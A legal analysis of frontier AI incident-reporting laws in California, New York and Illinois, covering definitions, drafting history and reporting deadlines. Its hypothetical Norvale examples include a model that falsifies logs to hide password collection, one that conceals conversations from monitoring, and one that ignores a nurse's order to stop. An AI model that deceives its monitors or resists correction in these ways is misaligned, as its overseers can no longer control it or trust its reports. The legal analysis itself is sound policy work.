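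The provision on cyberattacks and crimes applies only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", but it doesn't specify who the human must be. A hacker who approves each step of an attack is supervising the model in an ordinary sense, so the provision may not cover a $5 billion attack carried out this way, even though it covers the same attack by a model working alone. A court could avoid this result by holding that only oversight meant to prevent harm is "meaningful", but the text doesn't require that reading.

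The listed crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by false pretence, but not manslaughter or arson. Murder usually requires a particular state of mind. The statute treats the model's conduct as if a human had committed it, but does not specify what state of mind to assume. Developers may find cyberattacks easier to assess because the provision covers them whether or not they would be crimes.

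Evading control is the broadest of the three because it can lead to any kind of harm. The model itself must do the evading, so it is debatable whether this provision covers a user who tricks a model into ignoring its safety training.

None of the three covers an ordinary mistake. Suppose a model advises air traffic controllers and calculates a wrong altitude. A controller accepts it, and 300 people die in a collision. The model had human supervision, followed its users' instructions and had nothing to do with a weapon. The death toll is six times the statutory figure, but this is not a catastrophic risk, and Norvale has nothing to report unless one of the other limbs applies. The California committee discussed unreliable output, bias and single points of failure as risks of frontier models in its analysis, but the definition includes none of these.

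### What the definition excludes

The definition excludes three sources of risk, and a separate section excludes one kind of financial loss. The committee's analysis lists publicly accessible information, lawful federal activity and the loss of equity value among the exemptions that California's legislature added to address opponents' concerns. New York's statute has the same exclusions.

**Publicly accessible information.** A risk does not count if it comes from information that is available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. If Norvale's model repeats a passage from a chemistry textbook, the resulting risk is excluded because a criminal could have got the same information from the textbook. The committee linked the definition to "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what earlier technology already made possible.

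This exclusion is hardest to apply when a model combines public facts. For example, thirty papers might each contain one step of a dangerous procedure, and the model might put the steps in order and correct the user's errors. The better view is that the result is not "substantially similar" to the thirty papers, because the committee cited the ability to synthesise information as a reason for concern about frontier models. The exclusion covers only information, so if a model uses published code to break into a hospital's network, its developer could not rely on the code being public.

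**Lawful federal activity.** If the armed forces lawfully use a model in an operation that kills more than 50 people, the risk of those deaths is not a catastrophic risk. Unlawful federal activity can still count, as can the activity of state police or a foreign government. It is unclear whether a private contractor's work for a federal agency is "activity of the federal government".

The statute excludes harm from a model working alongside other programs if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. For example, if a hospital uses Norvale's model to write appointment reminders and a separate dosing program in the same computer system poisons 60 patients, the model's presence does not create a catastrophic risk. This exclusion adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

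Under section 1423, set out in New York State Senate's *Loss of equity* (2026), a fall in the value of shares is not damage to or loss of property. If a cyberattack destroys $300 million of a bank's data and the bank's shares then lose $4 billion in value, only the $300 million counts toward the threshold. Stealing shares is different from reducing their value, so the theft of $1.2 billion in shares would probably pass it.

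The exclusions do not apply to the parts of the definition covering model weights and loss of control, because those parts do not use the term "catastrophic risk". If a model escapes control and uses instructions from a public website to injure someone, the event is still reportable.

### Three events near the threshold

Three invented events involving Norvale's model show how the thresholds work. Under the strict reading of "materialization", an event counts only if its losses exceed one of the statutory figures. Under the wider reading, any harm is enough if the event carried a foreseeable and material risk of exceeding one.

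In the first event, a user follows the model's expert-level instructions for making a nerve agent and releases it in a station. Forty people die and nobody else is seriously injured. In the second, the model makes unrelated errors in 60 hospitals over a year, and one patient dies at each hospital. In the third, a user tells the model to attack a payments company and leaves it to work alone. The attack destroys data worth $900 million and injures nobody.

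| Event | Catastrophic risk limb, strict reading | Catastrophic risk limb, wider reading | Other limbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 deaths in one nerve agent attack | No, because 40 is below 51 | Yes, if more than 50 casualties were a foreseeable and material risk | None, because the user had authorised access and the model obeyed |
| 60 deaths in 60 unrelated hospital events | No, because each incident has one death | No, because ordinary errors are not a listed kind of conduct | None, unless the model was out of control |
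| $900 million cyberattack | No, because the loss is below $1 billion | Yes, if a loss above $1 billion was a foreseeable and material risk | None, unless the model also deceived Norvale's monitoring |

Small changes to the facts would bring each event within the definition. Eleven serious injuries at the station would push the nerve agent attack past the threshold on both readings. If the model had caused each hospital death by ignoring an order to stop, the loss-of-control limb would cover each one, and Norvale might have 60 incidents to report. The cyberattack would pass the threshold on both readings if it destroyed another $101 million of data.

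The choice of reading matters most for the cyberattack. Because it hurt nobody and involved no deception, only the catastrophic risk part of the definition can apply. On the strict reading, a developer would not have to tell the state if its model, acting on its own, destroyed $900 million of property.

### When a catastrophic risk has materialised

In ordinary usage, a risk materialises when the feared event happens, and 40 deaths are arguably not the event this definition is concerned with. The committee's analysis also supports the strict reading, because it describes catastrophic risks as ones that "would result in" losses on the statutory scale. Under that reading, developers can check a number, whereas the wider one requires them to estimate how much worse an event could have been.

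The wording of this part of the definition gives some support to the wider reading, on which the risk materialises when the dangerous event takes place, such as the release of the nerve agent, and the harm is whatever follows. The text covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which makes the harm a consequence of the materialisation. If a risk materialised only once the full harm had occurred, the words "harm resulting from" would add very little.

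The purpose of reporting also favours the wider reading. The California committee said the aim was to identify and mitigate potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". On the strict reading, this limb applies only after a catastrophe has happened. The committee gave "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon" as an example of a critical incident. That goes further than either reading, because an unused weapon may not have harmed anyone. The example shows that the committee had early warning in mind, but it also suggests that the committee's analysis is not a precise guide to the text.

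Another part of New York's law offers weaker evidence. The reporting section, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, requires a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident "poses an imminent risk of death". An event can therefore be a critical safety incident while people are still in danger, which fits with reporting before losses peak. But it is also consistent with the strict reading, because an attack that has already killed 51 people may go on to kill more.

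Published summaries do not settle which reading is correct. Goodwin describes this part of California's definition as "harm resulting from a catastrophic risk", which omits "materialization" and suggests the wider reading. The longer summary in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* describes it as the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", which omits "harm" and suggests the strict reading, and neither source discusses the difference.

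The wider reading needs a limit, or it would cover trivial events. A model capable of a $1 billion cyberattack might take down a bakery's website and cost the owner $500. The sensible limit is to require that the event itself carried a foreseeable and material risk of passing the threshold. An attack on a national payments network would then count even if engineers kept the loss to $5 million, but the attack on the bakery would not.

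Although the strict reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, the wider reading, with this limit, is closer to the law's purpose. A cautious developer would report an event that qualifies only under the wider reading, because the report would be exempt from public-records requests and a large developer that failed to file a required report could face a penalty.

### Measuring an increase in risk

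The deception limb requires "materially increased catastrophic risk" but does not state the baseline against which the increase is measured. At least three baselines are possible: the risk without any frontier AI, the risk the developer had already attributed to its model, and the risk that other companies' models already create.

The choice of baseline can decide whether an increase in risk is "material". Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack with more than 50 casualties is 2% without frontier AI, and Norvale estimated at release that its model raised this to 2.5%. Norvale then finds that the model has been hiding dangerous conversations from its monitoring, and revises the estimate to 3%. The risk is now half again as high as it would be without frontier AI, and a fifth higher than Norvale first estimated. If a competitor's model already brings the chance to 3%, Norvale could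 argue that its own model adds nothing. Even with an agreed baseline, the statute does not specify whether a rise of a fifth is "material".

Real estimates are also much less precise than these. The $500 billion estimate for cybercrime has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so an increase of a fifth would be hard to detect. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold.

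Developers' published safety frameworks offer several possible baselines. California's law requires large developers to describe how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities but, as the committee's analysis notes, does not prescribe a particular standard. Anterola and colleagues quote OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and report that Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. OpenAI's cyber thresholds specify no baseline. For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI compares its researchers' output with their 2024 level, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

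These differences have already led companies to treat similar capabilities differently. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI placed the model in its "High" category for cyber risk and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anterola and colleagues report that this did not activate the company's main safety policy, which had no cyber threshold. Anthropic had put off setting one in an earlier version of the policy, then dropped the cyber category in the February 2026 version. It does have capability tiers for cyberattacks in a separate framework, which it wrote to comply with California's law.

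OpenAI also has a separate legal framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers catastrophic risks "as defined under the TFAIA", another name for SB 53. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for how it defines the most serious risks. The company therefore takes its definition of catastrophic risk from the law, which leaves the method of measurement to the company. Neither the law nor the company supplies a baseline for measuring an increase.

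Outside assessors have found similar gaps. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme, or covertly work against its developers. The company had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers wrote their own definition, drawing partly on the RAISE Act's figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 22% for setting a risk tolerance, and recommended stating the tolerance as a probability and a severity for each type of risk. A developer that did this could compare its risk estimate after discovering deception with the stated tolerance.

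Most of these thresholds also measure how much a model can help someone cause harm, but the deception limb concerns whether deceptive behaviour makes a catastrophe more likely. When a developer catches a model falsifying a log, the model's skill at biology may be unchanged, but the developer can rely less on its monitoring. A capability threshold does not measure that loss of reliability.

The most workable baseline is probably the developer's own latest risk assessment. For large developers, the regular summaries sent to DIGIT would give the state a dated document for comparison, at least for risks from internal use. Vague summaries would make a poor baseline, and a developer that had rated its model as very risky from the start could more easily deny that the risk had increased. Norvale, which is too small to have to file summaries or publish a framework, might have to reconstruct a baseline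 after discovering the deception.

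## How the definition was drafted in California, New York and Illinois

The four events that New York now counts as critical safety incidents match those in a July 2025 draft of California's SB 53, with one large difference. The draft made the theft of a model's weights reportable even if nobody was injured. Legislators added the condition of death or bodily injury in September 2025, in amendments meant to answer opponents. By then, New York had passed a different and mostly broader definition, taken almost word for word from SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. New York replaced that definition with California's in March 2026, and Illinois adopted the same wording later that year.

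### SB 1047 and the working group

California's legislature passed SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have made developers report every "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General. An incident qualified if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by one of four means:

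- A model autonomously does something other than what a user requested.
- Someone steals, misuses or accidentally releases the weights, or gets unauthorised access to them, or the weights escape.
- Technical or administrative controls fail critically.
- Someone uses the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

None of these required an injury, only an increase in risk, and the bill did not say how large the increase had to be. The bill also left unclear whether the four means described the incident itself or the way a later harm might happen. If they described the later harm, a burglary at a developer's office could count because it made a theft of the weights more likely.

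Critical harm included mass casualties caused by weapons of mass destruction. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by crimes a model commits with limited human oversight. "Other grave harms" of comparable severity counted too. The bill did not define "mass casualties", so a developer would have had to guess how many victims the term required as well as the size of the risk.

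In his veto message, reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom criticised the bill for regulating models by their size and cost and ignoring how people use them. He did not object to the incident definition. He then convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley.

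The group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended an "adverse event reporting system" that would require developers to report and allow users to do so. It cited other fields in which governments collect reports of "medical complications, equipment malfunctions, near misses, and other unforeseen hazards". A definition based on this advice would include some events that hurt nobody. But the group also urged policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the risk that models add to earlier technology, which is a reason for a shorter list. Supporters of SB 53 quoted the passage on adverse events, while the trade groups that wanted changes quoted the passage on marginal risk.

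### Three versions of SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, listed specific events instead of defining an incident as something that raises risk. The committee's two analyses of the bill, from July and September 2025, show how the description of each event changed.

| Event | Draft of 8 July | Amendments agreed for the 16 July hearing | Text after the 5 September amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or changing or copying of, model weights | Always reportable | No change | Reportable only if death or bodily injury results |
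| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Risk of more than 100 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Casualty figure cut to 50 | Same figures, but from a single incident and with several exclusions |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury or damage to "rights in money or property" | Financial wording simplified to damage to, or loss of, property | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
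| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside a test designed to elicit it | No change | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| First time a model reaches a danger threshold | Not included | Reportable | Not included |
| Models covered | All foundation models of a large developer | No change | Frontier models only |

The July amendments would have added a fifth reportable event, which had no counterpart in SB 1047. A developer would have had to tell the state when one of its models first reached a "dangerous capability or catastrophic risk threshold" in the developer's own safety protocol. In its July analysis, the committee quoted two companies that had recently described models close to such thresholds. Google reported in its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote that its models were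 "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

This fifth event would have given the state its earliest warning, before anyone had misused the model or lost control of it. But each company chose its own thresholds and could delay reporting by setting them high. Reaching a threshold is also arguably a test result, not an incident. The event was gone by September, and the committee did not explain why. Under the enacted law, large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, so the state can still learn of a dangerous capability, though often later and without an incident report.

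According to the committee's September analysis, the amendments limited "certain categories" of incident to those that actually result in harm. That description fits only the change to the model weights category. The loss of control category already required harm in July, and the September amendments removed property damage from the harms that count. The deception category still requires no harm, but the amendments added a requirement of increased catastrophic risk.

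The enacted text does not require a report when an intruder copies the weights of a model from Norvale, the hypothetical developer discussed earlier, and nobody is injured. The July draft would have covered that theft, as well as the earlier hypothetical warehouse accident in which a model that has escaped its supervisor's control destroys $40 million of medical equipment. Some of the July draft's breadth survives in California's separate definition for whistleblowers.

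The definition of catastrophic risk also narrowed between July and September. The July draft covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", which would have included a hacker who used a model as an assistant and approved every step. The enacted text requires the model to act with no meaningful human oversight. The July draft also counted losses from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so a million small frauds run as one scheme could together have passed the $1 billion threshold. Under the enacted law, each incident counts separately.

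The committee's statements of purpose are better evidence of what the July draft was for than of what the enacted definition means, because the committee carried them forward after the bill had narrowed. Its September analysis describes reporting as a way to catch potential harms before they become catastrophes, which seems to favour a broad reading of the enacted definition. The same sentence appears in the July analysis, when the definition included every theft of weights. The committee's example of a reportable event, a developer detecting that its model helped develop a bioweapon, also dates from July.

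### What industry asked for

The committee attributed the September changes as a whole to opponents' concerns, and many of the changes match specific requests. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups complained that the bill's terms "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "dangerous capability" overlapped. They argued that existing software could already "assist in a cyberattack", and that covering schemes and courses of conduct as well as single incidents vastly expanded the bill. They also suggested excluding publicly available data, federal operations and cases where the model's contribution was not material.

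The September text met all of these points. It merged dangerous capability into catastrophic risk, removed assistance with cyberattacks, limited the losses to a single incident and added the three exclusions. The trade groups had also suggested excluding cyber threats and theft by deception altogether, but the text did not go that far.

Another trade association, the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright. It argued that companies might face liability for what a model "might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". Requiring a death or injury partly answers this objection. The association's letter also criticised wording that was not in the July definition, such as the phrase "materially likely".

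Supporters replied that the definition was already narrow. The Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, called the events "tightly defined" and said the bill's requirements were minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily. The committee wrote that the catastrophic risk threshold would capture "only the most dire situations". Anthropic supported the September version. In a letter reproduced in the committee's September analysis, it argued that without a law, competition could push developers to do less safety work and disclose less about it.

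The committee's reply is convincing for catastrophic risk but not for the other events in the July draft. An unauthorised change to a model's weights could be trivial, but the July text would still have required a report. Legislators could have limited the event to serious thefts or to unreleased models. Requiring an injury excluded the trivial cases but also the worst thefts, whose consequences might take months to appear.

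The trade groups argued that a developer cannot report incidents in a system it does not control, and in September they were still asking for an explicit limit on the duty to report incidents in models that other companies modify. SB 1047 had included such a limit. According to the legislature's summary, the duty covered a modified copy only if the developer controlled it. SB 53 does not include one, and leaves open whether developers must report incidents in modified copies they do not control.

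### New York's "safety incident"

New York's RAISE Act began much closer to SB 1047. A New York bill gets a new letter each time its sponsor amends and reprints it, and the version with each letter is called a print. In the A print, published by the New York State Senate as S. 6953-A, a "safety incident" was one of four kinds of event:

- a frontier model autonomously behaving in a way that no user had requested;
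- theft, misappropriation, malicious use, accidental release or escape of the weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

Any of these was reportable if it happened in a way that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". This wording cleared up the ambiguity in SB 1047, because the incident itself now had to be one of the four kinds. Under SB 1047, the incident also had to increase the risk, but under New York's bill it only had to provide evidence that the risk was higher. Suppose Norvale discovers that a filter meant to block questions about nerve agents has never worked. The discovery does not make the model more dangerous, but it is evidence that the danger is greater than Norvale had believed.

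The four kinds of event were so broad that they excluded very little. For example, a model that installs a missing program without being told to is acting autonomously and not at a user's request, and an employee's teenager who borrows a work account is making unauthorised use of the model. Whether an event was reportable therefore depended almost entirely on the phrase "demonstrable evidence", for which the bill set no standard.

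New York defined critical harm more precisely than SB 1047 did. It meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model's own conduct that would be a crime if a human had done it. The crime had to be one in the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. New York left out SB 1047's open-ended category of other grave harms.

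The legislature passed the B print in June 2025. It kept the four kinds of event and the evidence test, but differed from the A print in three ways that bear on what developers would have reported:

| Point | A print | B print, as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Critical harm that has already happened | Not listed as an incident in its own right | A "known incidence of critical harm" is a safety incident |
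| Human involvement when a model commits a crime | The model acts with "limited" human intervention | The model acts with no meaningful human intervention |
| Harm that another person inflicts | Counts if the developer made it "substantially easier or more likely" | Counts only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and reasonable measures could have prevented the harm |

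The first change closed a gap in the A print, under which a developer whose model had just contributed to 100 deaths still had to fit the disaster into one of the four kinds of incident and show that it was evidence of increased risk. The other two changes narrowed the definition of critical harm, and therefore of incidents, because each of the four kinds had to point towards a critical harm. If a criminal used Norvale's model to plan an attack with a biological weapon, it was enough under the A print that the model had made the attack substantially easier. Under the B print, Norvale could also argue that nobody could have foreseen the crime or reasonably prevented it.

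The B print also dropped the A print's yearly audits and its protections for whistleblowers. The California committee's July analysis lists both as features of the RAISE Act, and its September analysis still lists the whistleblower protections. Both analyses cite the A print, which was already out of date.

### What the chapter amendment changed

The chapter amendment of March 2026 replaced "safety incident" and "critical harm" with California's two definitions. New York kept its 72-hour reporting period but little else of its original reporting scheme. The phrase "critical safety incident" had appeared once before, in a clause of the A print about sharing disclosures with the Attorney General. The bill never defined the phrase, which was probably a mistake for "safety incident".

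| Event | Text passed in June 2025 | Text in force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A large disaster has happened | Reportable at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | Reportable if a catastrophic risk has materialised and caused harm; the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| A model acts without a user's request | Reportable with demonstrable evidence of increased risk | Reportable if it is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury |
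| Someone steals the weights, or they escape | Reportable with demonstrable evidence of increased risk | Reportable if access, modification or copying is unauthorised and results in death or bodily injury |
| Safety controls fail critically | Reportable with demonstrable evidence of increased risk | No equivalent, unless the model deceived its developer to subvert them |
| Someone uses the model without authorisation | Reportable with demonstrable evidence of increased risk | No equivalent |
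| A model deceives its developer | Not listed separately, though it could count as autonomous behaviour or a failure of controls | Reportable outside a test designed to elicit it, if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The largest loss in reporting coverage is the theft of model weights that has not yet injured anyone. If a criminal gang copied Norvale's most capable model, the old text would almost certainly have required a report, because the gang's having an unmonitored copy is good evidence of increased risk.

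The new definition also no longer covers ordinary failures of safety controls. Suppose an engineer's mistake switches off Norvale's filter for questions about biological weapons, and for a week the model answers them in expert detail. Under the old text, this would have been a critical failure of a technical control, and the answers would have been the evidence of risk. Under the new text, it is a critical safety incident only if harm follows, because the model deceived nobody and nobody lost control of it.

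The change in the underlying threshold also narrowed coverage in some less visible ways. The old definition of critical harm did not require the damage to come from a single incident, so the damage from thousands of thefts committed by a model on its own could have added up to $1 billion. It also included crimes such as arson and manslaughter, which the new list omits. The old definition of a frontier model covered smaller models produced by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a larger model's output. The new definition covers such a model only if it passes the computing threshold itself.

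In exchange, New York's new text requires some reports that the old one did not. The incident in which the hospital model ignored a nurse's order and injured two patients is now reportable. Under the old text, Norvale could have argued that an overdose in one ward is not evidence that 100 people might die. A foreseeable attack with 60 victims can now count as a catastrophic risk, where the old threshold was 100. Evading human control can also count, even if the model commits no crime. Deception now has its own entry, so developers no longer have to work out which broader category covers it.

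SB 1047's evidence test remains in one of the four events. The deception event requires conduct that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which closely resembles SB 1047's "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" but adds the word "materially".

Hochul's stated reason for the change was consistency. When she signed the bill, she described it as building on California's framework and giving the two states a common benchmark. A shared definition saves developers from assessing the same event under two different tests and makes the states' yearly summaries easier to compare. Either definition would have provided this consistency if both states had used it, but New York adopted the narrower one because California had already enacted it and Hochul could not change California's law.

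The change was a poor one for a government that wants early warning. It gave up reports of events inside a company, which outsiders have little chance of seeing, for reports that mostly concern people already injured, which hospitals, police or courts might learn of anyway. The new text is easier to apply, though, because a developer can usually establish whether someone died or was injured, while careful lawyers could disagree about almost any case under "demonstrable evidence".

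### Illinois

Illinois legislators had other definitions to choose from. One bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, used "critical harm" with New York's old threshold of 100 people or $1 billion. Another, Representative Daniel Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have let both frontier developers and large chatbot providers report a "safety incident" involving frontier models or chatbots.

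The bill that became law in Illinois took California's approach. In May 2026 the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* replaced the entire text of an existing bill with the new act. The enrolled version, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lists the same four critical safety incidents in California's words. Its definition of catastrophic risk also uses California's figures, three kinds of conduct and three exclusions (public information, lawful federal activity and other software).

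The differences are in the supporting definitions:

- **Frontier developer.** California's definition includes a person who has started training a model and "intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. Illinois refers to a person who trains a frontier model, or initiates its training, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and does not mention intention. A company halfway through its first large training run would therefore have a better argument in Illinois that the law does not yet apply to it.
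- **Artificial intelligence.** California defines "artificial intelligence model". Illinois defines only "artificial intelligence", by reference to an earlier state law on digital voices and likenesses, and adds that the term includes generative AI. The act then uses "artificial intelligence model" without defining it. This is unlikely to matter for a large language model.
- **Deploy.** In California, giving a third party a model mainly to develop or evaluate it is not deployment. Illinois adds "researching" to the list. A developer could still have to report an incident in a research partner's laboratory, because none of the four events depends on deployment and catastrophic risk also covers development, storage and use.
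- **Person.** The standard list of organisations in these bills includes a "business trust". The Illinois act has a comma between the two words, so that "business" and "trust" are separate entries. The list ends with a general category for other nongovernmental organisations, so the comma probably changes nothing.
- **Whistleblowers.** Illinois protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, as California does, but it uses the reporting definition for this purpose too. An employee who guards weights against purely financial theft has a weaker claim to be covered than in California, where the separate whistleblower definition includes property damage.

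Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report, as New York does, and encourages reports about foundation models below the computing threshold, as California does.

Illinois politicians gave reasons for having a law, but not for what it should count as an incident. Before signing the bill, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to the Daily Herald. The Illinois Senate Democrats quoted the sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, on the "responsibility to confront the catastrophic risks" of AI systems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as "a de facto national compliance standard", because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as nationwide.

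If that is right, compromises made in Sacramento in September 2025, including the rule that a theft of weights does not count until someone is hurt, now determine what developers across the country must report. Illinois's emergency management agency must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, starting by 1 January 2029, and may use it to recommend changes to any part of the act, including the definition.

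## When a developer must report, and who decides

California, New York and Illinois list the same four critical safety incidents. But a developer may have to report an incident to New York weeks before it has to report it to California, because the states set different deadlines and start them from different kinds of knowledge. In all three states, the developer is the first to judge whether an event is on the list, often with evidence that nobody else has.

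### What starts the deadline

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report. The period runs from "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", or from the developer learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The developer makes the determination, but the second trigger depends on the facts it has, so the 72 hours can start before anyone at the company has reached a conclusion.

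It makes more sense for the earlier trigger to start the deadline, though the word "or" leaves some room for argument. If a developer could comply by reporting within 72 hours of whichever trigger came later, the reasonable-belief trigger would almost never matter, because the facts nearly always come before the determination. Illinois avoids the problem by using only the reasonable-belief trigger, also with a 72-hour deadline, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

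California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report after "discovering the critical safety incident", according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The statute doesn't define "discovering", which could mean having good grounds to think an incident has happened or confirming that it has. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, had an explicit reasonable-belief trigger. SB 53 doesn't, which suggests that discovery requires more than reasonable belief. But SB 53 also tells courts to construe the act liberally, and letting a developer postpone discovery by postponing its conclusions would defeat the purpose of a deadline.

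An analysis by the California State Assembly's privacy committee described the deadline as 15 days "of the incident". The enacted wording is different, which matters because a deadline that ran from the incident could expire before the developer knew the incident had happened.

None of the three laws specifies whose knowledge counts as the developer's. An engineer may recognise a problem a week before the company's lawyers hear about it. Courts ordinarily treat what employees learn in the course of their duties as known to their employer, so a developer would be unwise to count the reporting deadline from the day its lawyers found out.

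A developer can also know every fact and still be unsure how the law applies, for example about whether a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". New York's second trigger refers to learning facts, so the 72 hours probably keep running while the developer debates the legal question. California's wording gives a developer a better argument for waiting, because the developer could say it had discovered the event but not yet that the event was a critical safety incident.

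### One incident, three deadlines

The earlier electricity grid example shows how far apart the deadlines can be. The fictional company Norvale uses its model to maintain software for a grid operator, and the model writes false log entries to hide that it is collecting passwords for the control systems. This meets the part of the definition that covers deception, so it counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. Suppose it happens in 2027, when all three laws will be in force.

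- **Day 0, 1 March.** A routine comparison shows that the model's activity log doesn't match the network records. The cause could be a faulty clock.
- **Day 2, 3 March.** An engineer sees that the missing activity consists of requests for the grid's passwords, and that the log describes harmless file checks at exactly those times. She suspects that the model is hiding what it did.
- **Day 20, 21 March.** Norvale's investigators rule out a software bug and a dishonest employee, and conclude that the model deceived the monitoring system.

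The engineer's suspicion alone doesn't start the reporting period in New York or Illinois, but the facts behind it might. False entries that cover up access to a power grid are probably enough for a reasonable belief, even though Norvale hasn't yet ruled out every innocent explanation.

| Law | What starts the deadline | Date it starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 3 March | 6 March |
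| Illinois | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 3 March | 6 March |
| California, if good grounds amount to discovery | The same facts | 3 March | 18 March |
| California, if discovery requires confirmation | The investigators' conclusion | 21 March | 5 April |

On the last reading, California's deadline is 30 days after New York's, and a slower investigation would delay it further. If the investigators needed 60 days, Norvale would have until 15 May to report to California, while the New York and Illinois deadlines would still be 6 March.

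If the engineer had found only the mismatch on day 2, without the password requests, the facts would not have supported a reasonable belief. The New York and Illinois deadlines would then depend on when the investigators found enough evidence, and might fall as late as 24 March. A slow investigation can therefore delay a report in these states too, because the developer learns the facts later. The reporting sections don't require a developer to investigate an anomaly within any particular time, or at all. From 2028, large developers in Illinois will have to describe in their published safety frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, according to the bill text published by the Illinois General Assembly, but this duty would not apply to a company of Norvale's size.

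In practice, New York's deadline may also determine when developers report elsewhere. A developer that files in New York on 6 March must explain why the event is a critical safety incident. It would then struggle to argue that, for the purposes of California's law, it discovered the same incident two weeks later.

### Imminent danger

All three states have a separate rule for emergencies. A developer that discovers an incident is about to kill or seriously injure someone has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. This need not be the office that collects incident reports. If Norvale learned on 4 March that someone was about to use the stolen passwords to cut power to a hospital, it might call the police or the FBI by 5 March, and DIGIT, New York's AI office, would not necessarily hear about it. The rule also doesn't require Norvale to warn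 the hospital.

The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, and loss of control isn't one until it causes death or bodily injury. If a model keeps raising infusion doses after a nurse orders it to stop, the rule doesn't apply until the extra doses injure a patient, however imminent the danger. Once one patient is injured, the developer must alert an authority about the risk to other patients. The rule works better for deception, which can qualify as a critical safety incident before anyone is hurt.

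The 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger starts with discovery in all three states. New York and Illinois apply their reasonable-belief test to the 72-hour deadline but not to this one, so a developer there with strong but unconfirmed evidence of imminent danger might have to report within 72 hours, while it is arguable whether the 24-hour deadline has started.

In New York and California, the ordinary reporting duty is "subject to" the paragraph containing the 24-hour rule. This is more naturally read to mean that both duties apply, since otherwise the most urgent incidents could be missing from the state's records, though a developer might take it to mean that an emergency call replaces the ordinary report. Illinois has no "subject to" wording, and Morrison Foerster describes the state's emergency notice as separate.

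### The compromise over 72 hours

The 72-hour period predates New York's law. It was in California's SB 1047, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, which calls the timeline "aggressive". California's legislature changed it to 15 days in SB 53, while New York's kept the 72 hours in the bill it passed in June 2025.

When Governor Hochul and New York's legislators agreed to rewrite the RAISE Act, they combined California's list of events with New York's deadline. The June 2025 text started the reporting period when the developer learned of a safety incident or learned facts supporting a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The final text kept the reasonable-belief trigger but replaced the other with the developer's determination that an incident had occurred. This change has little effect as long as the reasonable-belief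 trigger works independently, but it would matter a great deal if a court let developers count from whichever trigger came later.

A shorter deadline is most useful when an event is still developing and the government can do something about it. The final definition dropped most events of that kind, so New York kept a fast deadline for a list of mostly past harms. The deadline still has some value because a model that has injured one person may injure others, and because developers must report deception even if it has not yet caused harm.

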